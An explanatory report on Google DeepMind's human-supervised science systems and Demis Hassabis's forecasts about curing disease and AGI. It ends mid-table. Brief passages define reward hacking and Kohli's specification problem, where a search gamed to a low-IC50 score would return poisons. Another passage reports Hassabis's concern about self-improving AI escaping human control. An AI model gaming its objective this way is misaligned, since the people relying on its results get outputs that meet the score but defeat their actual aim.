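# Google DeepMind's human-supervised science systems and Demis Hassabis's forecasts of curing disease

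## The systems, the people and the steps of a research project

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, builds commercial products and AI systems for scientific research. The best known of these scientific systems start work only after a person gives them a problem. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory and ran it until August 2026, nonetheless predicted in a 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI could help eliminate all disease within about a decade, according to Analytics India Magazine.

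AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make it up. Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025 as the "AI co-scientist", takes a research problem in plain language and returns ranked hypotheses with proposals for testing them. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to write and rewrite computer programs, and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test supplied by its users. (A chemistry system from 2023 has almost the same name as Co-Scientist, Coscientist without the hyphen. It is not Google's.)

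An agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps toward a goal, using tools such as web search, without a person directing each step. Co-Scientist is a team of agents. AlphaFold receives an input and returns a prediction, so it is not an agent. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the same distinction, classifying AlphaFold as specialized scientific AI and Co-Scientist among agents that still work with expert oversight.

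A human is "in the loop" when a person must supply or approve something at set points before the system continues or anyone uses its work. A system is more autonomous the more steps of a research project it carries out without a person making the decisions. An agent that runs thousands of searches unattended can therefore still have little autonomy if scientists decide what to study and which of its ideas to try.

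### Six steps, with a leukemia drug as the example

A research project has roughly six steps. The search for a drug that slows acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, involves all of them.

1. Choose the question. Someone decides that this leukemia deserves the effort, and then narrows the problem. Should the team design a new molecule, or look for an existing drug that doctors already prescribe for something else?
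2. Propose hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that the leukemia cells depend on a particular growth signal and would stop dividing without it. The protein that carries the signal then becomes the drug target, the molecule in the body on which the drug should act.
3. Define success. The team states in measurable terms what a good drug must do. A common measure is the IC50, the concentration of a drug that halves some activity such as cell survival; a lower figure means a more potent drug. A low IC50 in leukemia cells is not enough, because an ordinary poison would also achieve it. The definition has to require that healthy cells survive the same dose.
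4. Search for candidates. Chemists or software go through the possible molecules and pick out those most likely to meet the definition.
5. Test them against the world. Laboratory staff try the candidates in vitro, meaning on cells or tissue outside the body. Drugs that do well go on to animals and eventually to patients in clinical trials.
6. Judge the result and decide what comes next. Suppose the drug kills two kinds of leukemia cell and barely touches a third. The hypothesis may be wrong, the test may be poor, or the drug may suit only some patients, and the next experiment depends on which explanation the team believes.

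*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes much the same circuit, from existing knowledge to questions, hypotheses and experiments, then back to revised knowledge. King led the work on Adam, a robot system that ran its own experiments on yeast in the 2000s. By his strict standard, any break in the circuit makes the system a tool again. His version has no separate step for defining success. This section includes one because a machine can only search for results that fit the definition it was given, and whoever writes that definition has already settled part of the answer.

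*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new uses for old drugs. The researchers chose the question and limited the search to a curated list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Co-Scientist proposed and ranked pairings of drug and disease, each with a biological rationale, so it produced hypotheses and candidates together. Oncologists then read the 30 top-ranked proposals for acute myeloid leukemia and picked five drugs to test in the laboratory.

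The researchers chose four lines of leukemia cells for the test and one non-leukemia line for comparison, based partly on reasons from Co-Scientist and partly on reasons from a clinical expert. Three of the five drugs reduced the cells' survival. The team treated this as a quick check that the approach was viable and warned that it could not replace the animal and patient studies that a treatment needs.

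### What a supervisor supervises

Systems called "supervised" can differ in what the supervisor does. In the leukemia project, people intervened at nearly every step, but in other arrangements they intervene at only one or two.

People are least involved when they set the goal and leave the rest to the machine, but goals vary in how specific they are. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) separates setting a research area from formulating a specific question within it. By that division, someone who asks for "something useful about leukemia" decides far less than someone who asks for a ranking of 2,300 named drugs. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that does machine-learning research and writes it up, works in a subfield its user specifies. Co-Scientist works on a goal that scientists have already formulated. Jedlička makes the strong claim that, with current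 agents, the human role in research can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and watching over it.

A second way to control a system is to write an evaluator, a program that automatically scores each candidate solution. The system can then try a great many candidates without human supervision, as AlphaEvolve does. The person who writes the evaluator decides what counts as good but has almost no control over how the system achieves it, so a mistake in the score can have serious consequences. For example, a search that rewarded only a low IC50 in leukemia cells would return poisons. Raising the score without solving the intended problem is called reward hacking.

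People can also decide what gets tested. Laboratories can run only a few experiments, and a proposal that nobody selects has no effect. Three of the five leukemia drugs succeeded, but that result reflects the oncologists' judgment as well as Co-Scientist's ranking. The two contributions can't be separated without a comparison set of drugs that the oncologists had passed over. Gottweis and colleagues report that experts took part in all three of their biomedical validations.

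Finally, a person may come in only to check the result. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes its highest level of autonomy in roughly this way. The scientist provides an idea and a plan, including goals, metrics and a list of approaches that have already failed. The agent then runs one experiment after another without waiting for input, and the scientist reviews its reports from time to time.

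Selecting which outputs to report is another, less visible form of control. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* counts it separately. A researcher who runs a system ten times and publishes the best run has supervised it, although a reader of the paper may never learn of the other nine.

Several authors have tried to put all this on a single scale. King's runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
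|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs calculations or searches that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analyzing data or optimizing a given function | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2 | Joins several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the program, select, approve and pass information along |
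| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms subsidiary questions and runs a research program in a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

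By these descriptions AlphaFold belongs at level 1 and Co-Scientist at level 2. AlphaEvolve is harder to place. Optimizing a given function is level 1 work in King's wording, but AlphaEvolve tries a program, scores it and uses the score to write the next one. That is a closed loop of the kind he puts at level 3, with code in place of physical experiments. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses its own five-level scale, based on who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks and who has the authority to validate results. It lists Co-Scientist as a "mixed-initiative" system alongside The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. Going through the six steps one at a time shows which decisions people kept, which a level alone does not.

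King also insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong results. People may also keep a very capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. A scientist may therefore be involved in a step either because the machine cannot do it or because nobody wants it to. Co-Scientist, for example, has no automated laboratory of its own, so somebody else has to run the experiments. By contrast, doctors and regulators would want to keep the decision to give an untested drug to a patient however good the software became. This distinction matters for a forecast about curing disease because better AI removes the first kind of dependence on people but may leave the second unchanged.

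### Google DeepMind, Alphabet and Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind makes the systems, and any drugs that result will come largely from another organization within Alphabet. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to American regulators, describes the company as a collection of businesses, of which Google is the largest. DeepMind started in London in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory develops the Gemini models and scientific software, sometimes with other groups. The Co-Scientist team, for example, also included staff of Google Research and Google Cloud AI Research, with partners at Stanford, Imperial College London and elsewhere. Hassabis co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper.

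Hassabis founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs in 2021. In the founding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2021), he called it "a new Alphabet company" that would build on AlphaFold 2, the version of AlphaFold that had established DeepMind's reputation in biology. He became its chief executive while keeping the same job at DeepMind, partly to make collaboration between the two easier. Isomorphic is a sister company of Google rather than a department of Google DeepMind. Alphabet counts it among its "Other Bets", businesses outside Google that operate as independent companies, some with their own boards and outside investors.

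Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). In November it announced another $5 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Alphabet invested in both rounds. Hassabis remains chief executive, and Max Jaderberg is president. According to the November statement, the company's first drug programs are still on their way to clinical trials.

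Hassabis ran both organizations until August 5, 2026, when he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he was handing over the daily management of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a 13-year veteran of DeepMind and previously its chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and oversees the Gemini models and frontier research. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive.

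Other people central to Google's scientific work have left. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to the rival laboratory Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the day of the reshuffle. Nolan reported that Dean was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering and has Alphabet as a founding investor.

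In a message to staff, Hassabis gave two reasons for the change. He believes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is "close at hand", and he wants time to influence how it arrives. He also intends to do more at Isomorphic, because he sees no better way to prove AI's worth than to use it to help "finally cure diseases like cancer".

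## What Hassabis has said about curing disease and about AI's limits

In his August 2026 message to staff, Hassabis mentioned cancer as an example of what he hopes to cure, and he gave no date. In interviews he has gone further, speaking of curing all diseases, of "solving" them, and of designing a drug in weeks instead of years. These are separate claims, though reporters have often treated them as one. Most of the drugs a company designs in weeks may still fail in patients, and a cure found "with the help of AI" may depend just as much on doctors and clinical trials.

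### The forecast about disease

At The Times Tech Summit in October 2024, Hassabis predicted that AI could be capable of curing all diseases within ten years, according to Jones in *Deepmind chief predicts AI could cure all diseases within a decade*. The Lifeboat Foundation (2024) posted a short summary under the same title that month. Jones quotes Hassabis directly on AGI but only paraphrases him on disease. Later, the article describes the prediction more narrowly, as breakthroughs in treating disease within a decade, alongside progress on climate and energy. The article is therefore weak evidence that Hassabis said "all" on that occasion.

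Fanatical Futurist (2025), the website of the futurist Matthew Griffin, quotes Hassabis as saying on *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI". When the interviewer asked whether AI could eliminate disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so". He said "maybe" both times, and in the first statement he gave AI a helping role.

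Much of the coverage lost these hedges, though VentureBeat kept "one day maybe". Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) has "potentially" and "possibly" in its opening sentence, but its headline omitted "possibly" and added "just". Swastik (2025), in *AI can cure all diseases within 10 yrs*, dropped "maybe" from the headline and combined the two answers into a single quotation without "one day maybe", which made the decade the timeframe for the cure. Griffin's site said that AI "will be the end of all diseases" just before quoting the more cautious original.

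In the same interview Hassabis said that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* puts this remark beside its paraphrase of his disease forecast, so a reader can easily take the remark as the reason for the forecast. But the ten years cover much more than design. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis later used the same figure for the whole process from understanding a drug target to having a drug ready for the market. If design took four of those ten years, making it a thousand times faster would still leave the other six.

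At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2025, Hassabis said drug discovery could shrink from years to "maybe weeks or even days over the next 10 years", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*. Asked at the end to describe the world in ten years, he predicted AGI and a "new golden era of science" with benefits for energy and human health, but didn't mention an end to disease.

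The *Fortune* interview, recorded at Davos and published in February 2026, contains another figure that was overstated when it was reported. Hassabis said Isomorphic Labs wants to search for molecules and hypotheses on computers, which he called "hundreds, thousands of times more efficient than doing it in a wet lab", meaning a laboratory where people handle real chemicals and cells. He added that the laboratory would still have to validate the results and that human trials would follow. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article about the same interview, reported that drug discovery itself could become "1,000 times more efficient". That is a much larger claim, because Hassabis was comparing only the search. The article also included cures for major diseases in its description of medicine in 10 or 15 years. At that point in the transcript,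 which *Fortune* edited for length, Hassabis says that personalized medicine will be a reality and that medicine "won't look like it does today".

Alyson Shontell, the interviewer, remarked that Hassabis says "solve" all disease where others would say "cure". He did not address the remark. Solving a disease might include preventing it or controlling it with lifelong treatment, which could be an easier goal than curing it. But Hassabis uses both words and has not explained any difference between them.

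In mid-2026, Hassabis said at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, that Google hoped one day to "solve all disease", as AI Directory reported. In a conversation at Stanford the same week, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he complained that the field had too few achievements like AlphaFold to show the public. He said there should be twenty, and that people in AI should "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer".

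The interviewer Roberto Nickson brought up the ten-year date that week in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026). Nickson said Hassabis had been vocal about possibly curing all disease within ten years, and asked him whether commercial AI was holding back that work. Hassabis said it was not. He neither repeated nor corrected the date, so he may well still hold the view.

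His later statements are more restrained. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes the August message, which looks forward to "an incredible new age of discovery and wonder", with no deadline. In November he appeared on *Masters of Scale*, the investor Reid Hoffman's podcast. A Chinese-language summary, Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), reports him as saying that structure prediction is an important part of making drugs, but that molecular interactions, toxicity and efficacy still have to be worked out. It gives no date for curing any disease. *60 Minutes* is the only one of these occasions where Hassabis himself was recorded giving a date for the end of all disease.

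Other forecasters have claimed less. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in September 2026 that AI could help cure *most* diseases within five to ten years. This headline also omits the word "help". Amodei's forecast can come true even if the hardest diseases remain uncured. A forecast about all diseases includes rare genetic disorders with too few patients for an ordinary trial, and infections that have not appeared yet.

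### What he says AI cannot yet do

Hassabis has been more consistent about what AI lacks. On the day he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, an interviewer from the prize's website asked him what role such powerful tools left for the individual scientist. In the transcript, the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), he praised AI systems for finding patterns in data. But he said that for the foreseeable future they could not "figure out what the right question is to ask", or the right hypothesis or conjecture, and that "all of that's got to come from the human scientist."

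He repeated the point on *60 Minutes*, in the same interview as the disease forecast. He described current systems as "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there", because that is what they learned from. His next sentence was unclear, but CBS News presents it as an example of AI's lack of imagination, with the systems not yet able to produce a new question or "a new hypothesis that has not been thought of before". He did not expect this limit to last. Analytics India Magazine's summary of the interview includes the prospect that AI might generate scientific problems by itself within five to ten years.

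At the All-In Summit five months later, he said that AI could perhaps prove something a person gave it but "can't come up with a new conjecture yet or new hypothesis". By then Google had announced Co-Scientist, whose purpose is to propose hypotheses. Hassabis seems to have had a higher standard in mind, since he spoke of "true creativity" and contrasted intuitive leaps with incremental advances. He thought a great scientist might make such a leap by noticing a pattern from an unrelated subject.

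Hassabis explains this standard most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. He says there that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. Hassabis thinks solving a hard problem is impressive, but coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as Riemann's is much harder. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at proofs and still be unable to come up with such a conjecture.

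At the All-In Summit, Hassabis suggested testing for this ability by giving an AI system only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it can come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In the conversation with Manyika, he moved the cutoff to 1910 and the target to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which followed in 1915. He said the answer for current systems was "clearly no".

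Albergotti (2026), in *The link between AI for art and AI for science*, an article for the news site Semafor, reports that Hassabis calls this the Einstein test. In Albergotti's version, which has no cutoff year, the test is whether a model with only the evidence Einstein had could rediscover relativity. Albergotti's own answer is "Probably not".

The cutoff year affects how hard the test is. A system with a 1910 cutoff could read Einstein's 1907 argument linking gravity to acceleration, so it would start with one of the central ideas of general relativity. A system with a 1901 cutoff would have no such help from Einstein, although the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already published some of the relevant mathematics. In either case, the testers would have to keep every later text out of the training data. Far less text survives from before 1901 than current models learn from, so a failure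 might reflect the shortage of text more than a lack of imagination.

Hassabis also has a version based on games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program for the board game Go, found strategies that no professional had played. Hassabis asks whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go. This is harder to judge than the physics version because no one can look up the right answer.

Albergotti reports that, as of June 2026, Hassabis still believed AI had yet to form a concept that does more than extrapolate from what people already know. Hassabis said that "imagination is a type of simulation," and he suspects that what AI lacks involves understanding the physical world, which may require training on images and video as well as text.

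### AGI dates, and whether his view has shifted

Hassabis told Manyika that any candidate for AGI should be capable of "true intuitive leaps of discovery", so when he predicts when AGI will arrive, he is also predicting when AI will gain this ability.

His estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved closer since 2025. At AI Ascent 2026, an event run by the investment firm Sequoia, he said AGI was achievable by 2030, according to ChainCatcher. The AI Corner's newsletter on one of his Semafor interviews, *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, gives a range that starts sooner. The calendar years in this table come from adding each estimate to the year he made it.

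| Occasion | His estimate | Calendar years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *60 Minutes*, April 2025 | Five to 10 years | 2030–2035 | CBS News |
| All-In Summit, September 2025 | Five to 10 years | 2030–2035 | The Singju Post |
| AI Ascent, 2026 | By 2030 | 2030 or earlier | ChainCatcher |
| Stanford, week of Google I/O 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| Semafor interview, 2026 | Two to five years | 2028–2031 | The AI Corner |
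| Message to staff, August 2026 | "Close at hand" | None given | Axios |

The early end of Hassabis's range for AGI has hardly moved. He said in 2025 that it might arrive as soon as 2030, and in 2026 he still centered his estimate on that year. The late end is now about four years earlier, so he has mostly ruled out the slower scenarios. He told Nickson that he was now more confident in the date. At Stanford he explained that AI agents had become useful in people's work during 2026 and that several developments had arrived sooner than he expected.

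He has said less about how researchers will fill the gap. Jones reported that in October 2024 he thought AGI needed "two or three big innovations". At the All-In Summit he guessed that one or two breakthroughs were missing. He told Manyika he would not be surprised if AGI still needed a small number of breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. He also wanted systems that keep learning after training and that can solve Olympiad problems without failing at elementary mathematics. He dismissed rivals' talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense because current systems fall short in these ways.

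Hassabis's view of AGI's timing has shifted while his description of what AI lacks has barely changed, and the two are now hard to reconcile. He told Manyika that AI would remain a tool "for the next decade or so", that "conjectures and hypotheses are going to come from the human experts", and that the systems might become more like collaborators after that. A decade from early 2026 ends around 2036, which matched the late end of his 2025 range for AGI. But if a system capable of Einstein's leaps arrives in 2030, AI would be able to form its own hypotheses about six years earlier than he told Manyika. Hassabis may expect scientists to take years to adopt such a system, or he may not have updated the older statement.

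Hassabis's reasons for keeping people involved go beyond what AI lacks. On *Masters of Scale*, as Sina summarizes it, he worried about AI systems that improve themselves in a closed loop with no human review. Such a process might run faster than people could control. This reason for supervision would remain even if an AI passed the Einstein test. He wants developers to build tools that people can correct and stop.

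### Why he expects AI to end disease

AlphaFold is Hassabis's main evidence. When he said on *60 Minutes* that drug design might take weeks, he admitted that this sounded incredible but said people used to think the same about protein structures. Structural biologists had needed decades to work out about 150,000 of them, and a single structure could take years. AlphaFold predicted about 200 million within a year. He reasons that if a 50-year-old problem could be solved so suddenly, other slow parts of medicine may speed up just as suddenly.

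The precedent applies better to some problems than to others. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective to maximize or minimize, and either enough data to learn from or a simulator to supply more. Protein folding had all of these. Finding a molecule that binds to a known protein fits the description fairly well. Curing Alzheimer's disease does not, because no program can calculate whether a treatment will improve a patient's memory, and the only sure test is to treat patients. Hassabis also said at the All-In Summit that biology and chemistry often lack enough data, and that for about five years his teams would have to combine machine learning with rules that scientists already know.

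Hassabis told the same audience that knowing a protein's structure is only one step in finding a drug, and that Isomorphic Labs is building "many adjacent AlphaFolds" for the other steps. These would help chemists design compounds that bind in the right place and cause no side effects. The plan depends on several more breakthroughs as large as AlphaFold.

The plan also moves experiments from the laboratory to the computer. Hassabis told Manyika that he had dreamed for more than 20 years of a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough for scientists to experiment on. He imagines it running perhaps orders of magnitude faster than laboratory work, which would then be used mainly to check the results. He sketched a long route that starts with AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which models how molecules interact in pairs. The next step might be to model a pathway, in which many molecules affect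 one another, and then a simple cell such as yeast. He hopes eventually to simulate a whole organism. A virtual yeast cell could teach biologists a great deal, but most diseases involve tissues and organs, which would come later in the plan.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he also hoped to cut the cost of discovering a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Isomorphic could then earn money from diseases common in rich countries and find cures for neglected ones without needing to profit from them. This is his answer to the objection that AI won't lead to cures for all diseases because drug companies ignore those whose patients can't pay.

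Nickson raised a different objection, that patients would still wait ten years for a cure if AI cut the search to weeks but validation still took ten years. Hassabis had already told him that nobody should simply trust a model's answer about a drug, and that laboratory tests and clinical trials would have to confirm it. But he also said that the search "takes all the time, and a lot of the cost". If that were literally true, faster search would remove most of the delay. That is doubtful, because trials take up part of the ten-year journey to market that Hassabis himself described.

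AGI is the most ambitious part of the argument. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that DeepMind's original business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He wants to apply AI to what he calls root-node problems, those near the root of the tree of knowledge, whose solutions open new branches of research. Protein folding was such a problem, in his view, because knowing the structures helps researchers study many diseases at once. A system that could solve root-node problems across biology would do far more for medicine than one that designed drugs one at a time. If AGI arrives in 2030, however, only about five years of the decade he mentioned on *60 Minutes* will remain, and any drug it designs will still need trials.

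Hassabis does not think every cure has to wait for AGI. He said at Stanford that if he had a magic wand, he would have had researchers build AGI more slowly, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but specialized systems like AlphaFold could have been curing diseases in the meantime. He did not say how many diseases he would expect such systems to cure, which matters a great deal for a forecast about curing all diseases.

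### A different emphasis from Pushmeet Kohli

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads Google DeepMind's science program, published *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus* as the conversation between Hassabis and Manyika. Kohli agrees that current AI remains a tool in scientists' hands, but he expects agents to take over work that Hassabis reserves for human experts. He writes that future systems will propose their own hypotheses, design and refine experiments, and look for the data they need, "with human oversight, of course".

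Kohli and Hassabis even describe Co-Scientist differently. Kohli says it generates novel hypotheses, and he takes its early laboratory results as a sign that AI will raise important questions "before anyone thinks to ask them". Hassabis told Nickson it was a fine-tuned version of Gemini with extra tools for tasks such as handling citations, searching the literature and reading graphs. Both descriptions can be accurate. A new proposal to try an old drug against leukemia is a novel hypothesis in Kohli's sense, but it would not count as an intuitive leap under the Einstein test.

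Kohli expects people to keep setting the questions. He reports that scientists have to describe their problems more precisely as agents become more powerful, because an agent tends to find solutions that violate assumptions they never wrote down. He calls this the specification problem. It is close to reward hacking, and the leukemia search that would return poisons is an example of both. Kohli concludes that researchers are changing from puzzle solvers into "architects of questions". This seems to conflict with his prediction that AI will ask questions before people do, unless he means that people will set the broad problem and agents will find narrower questions inside it.

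Kohli is also more specific about the near future of science and vaguer about disease. He predicts that within five years AI will have enabled dozens of breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize, although he says in the same passage that forecasting more than a few months ahead feels like "a fool's errand". His only claim about medicine is that future AI may "eliminate entire categories of disease", and he gives no date.

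## AlphaFold: a predictor for a problem that people had defined

Hassabis cites AlphaFold as a precedent for sudden progress in medicine. It succeeded on a problem that scientists had spent about 50 years preparing, though for most of that time few of them were thinking of AI. They had defined the problem, built a public archive of known protein structures and agreed on how to score new predictions.

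### The question, the archive and the contest

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). The version of the protein-folding problem that AlphaFold addresses is to work out the shape from the sequence alone.

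Trying every possible shape of a protein would take too long. By one estimate that Hill and Stein cite, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, a complete search would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^18 seconds. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, add that even with a list of candidate shapes, no formula was accurate enough to distinguish the right one from the many that looked almost as plausible.

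Meanwhile, structural biologists were collecting experimentally determined protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2, reports that researchers had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins by 2021.

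The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the field's early successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the answers. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore set up a blind test, which has run every two years since. The organizers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published. Teams typically have three weeks to respond, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction.

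CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their true positions when the predicted shape is laid over the real one. If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 70. A largely random model scores about 20. CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result, according to Hill and Stein, although Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95.

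Through 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. Jumper and colleagues report that its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

The predictions were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check, because it had failed for almost ten years to turn its X-ray data on one microbial protein into a structure. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the laboratory solved the structure easily.

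### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a shape

The user supplies an amino-acid sequence. Software searches databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species, and aligns them. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose that whenever one position in the chain changes to a bulkier amino acid, another position 80 places away changes to a smaller one. The two probably touch in the folded protein, since otherwise a change in one would not need a matching change in the other. The software can also look up known structures of similar proteins, but AlphaFold 2 does nearly as well without them.

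The neural network then works on two tables. One represents the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, with information about how the two relate in space. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network uses each table to revise the other. It also updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third, because the distances among any three amino acids have to be compatible. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, A and C can be at most 10 apart.

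The next part of the network turns these relations into three-dimensional coordinates. It starts with every amino acid at the same point and facing the same way, then moves and rotates each one separately. It can temporarily break the chain, which makes it easier to adjust all the parts at once. The whole network then runs several more times, each time with its previous output as an extra input.

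AlphaFold predicts a position for every atom except hydrogen and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A biologist can therefore rely on the high-scoring core of a protein and disregard a low-scoring end. The scores are a good guide on average but are sometimes wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with around 100 experimental structures, in which about 10% of the "very confidently" placed amino acids were meaningfully out of position.

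Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, with a penalty that grew with the distance between predicted and true atom positions. They also had a trained version predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those together with the experimental structures. Although nobody wrote the rules of folding into the program, people chose what it would predict, and earlier experiments supplied the answers it learned from.

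### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, so a drug designer needs to know how the two fit together. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, small molecules and other partners (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*).

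AlphaFold 3 generates atom positions by diffusion, a method also common in image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to the coordinates of a known structure, and the network learns to recover the originals. Removing a little noise mostly teaches it how neighboring atoms fit together, while removing a lot requires it to learn the overall arrangement. To make a prediction, the network starts from random noise and removes it in steps. AlphaFold 2's last stage used building blocks specific to amino acids, whereas diffusion can place the atoms of almost any molecule.

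The team tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. The model was far more accurate than standard docking programs, which calculate how a molecule might bind to a protein, even though those programs used information from the solved structure that would not be available in real use.

Diffusion introduced a new kind of error, in which the network may produce a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has none. The team reduced these hallucinations by training AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which represents such stretches as loose loops. Predictions also vary with the starting noise, so the standard procedure makes 25 and keeps the one with the highest confidence ranking.

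### Who did what in one discovery

AlphaFold, not being an agent, does all its repeated refinement within one prediction, and nothing more happens until someone submits another query.

This is also true of the AlphaFold Database, which Google DeepMind runs with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. They released the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and extended the collection a year later to nearly every known protein, leaving out viruses for safety reasons. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 paper on the database, which gives its size as over 214 million protein sequences. Biologists kept correcting the underlying sequences, but the predictions stayed the same. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with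 the sequence records of June 2025. Bertoni and colleagues have since updated the database to match those records.

Kohli lists malaria among the problems researchers are studying with AlphaFold. Hill and Stein describe a case from fertility research in more detail. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that a protein on the egg called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. The team then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer, and confirmed this in the laboratory. Researchers studying a disease protein would use AlphaFold in much the same way.

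| Step | Who did it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Pauli's team | Asking how Bouncer recognizes sperm |
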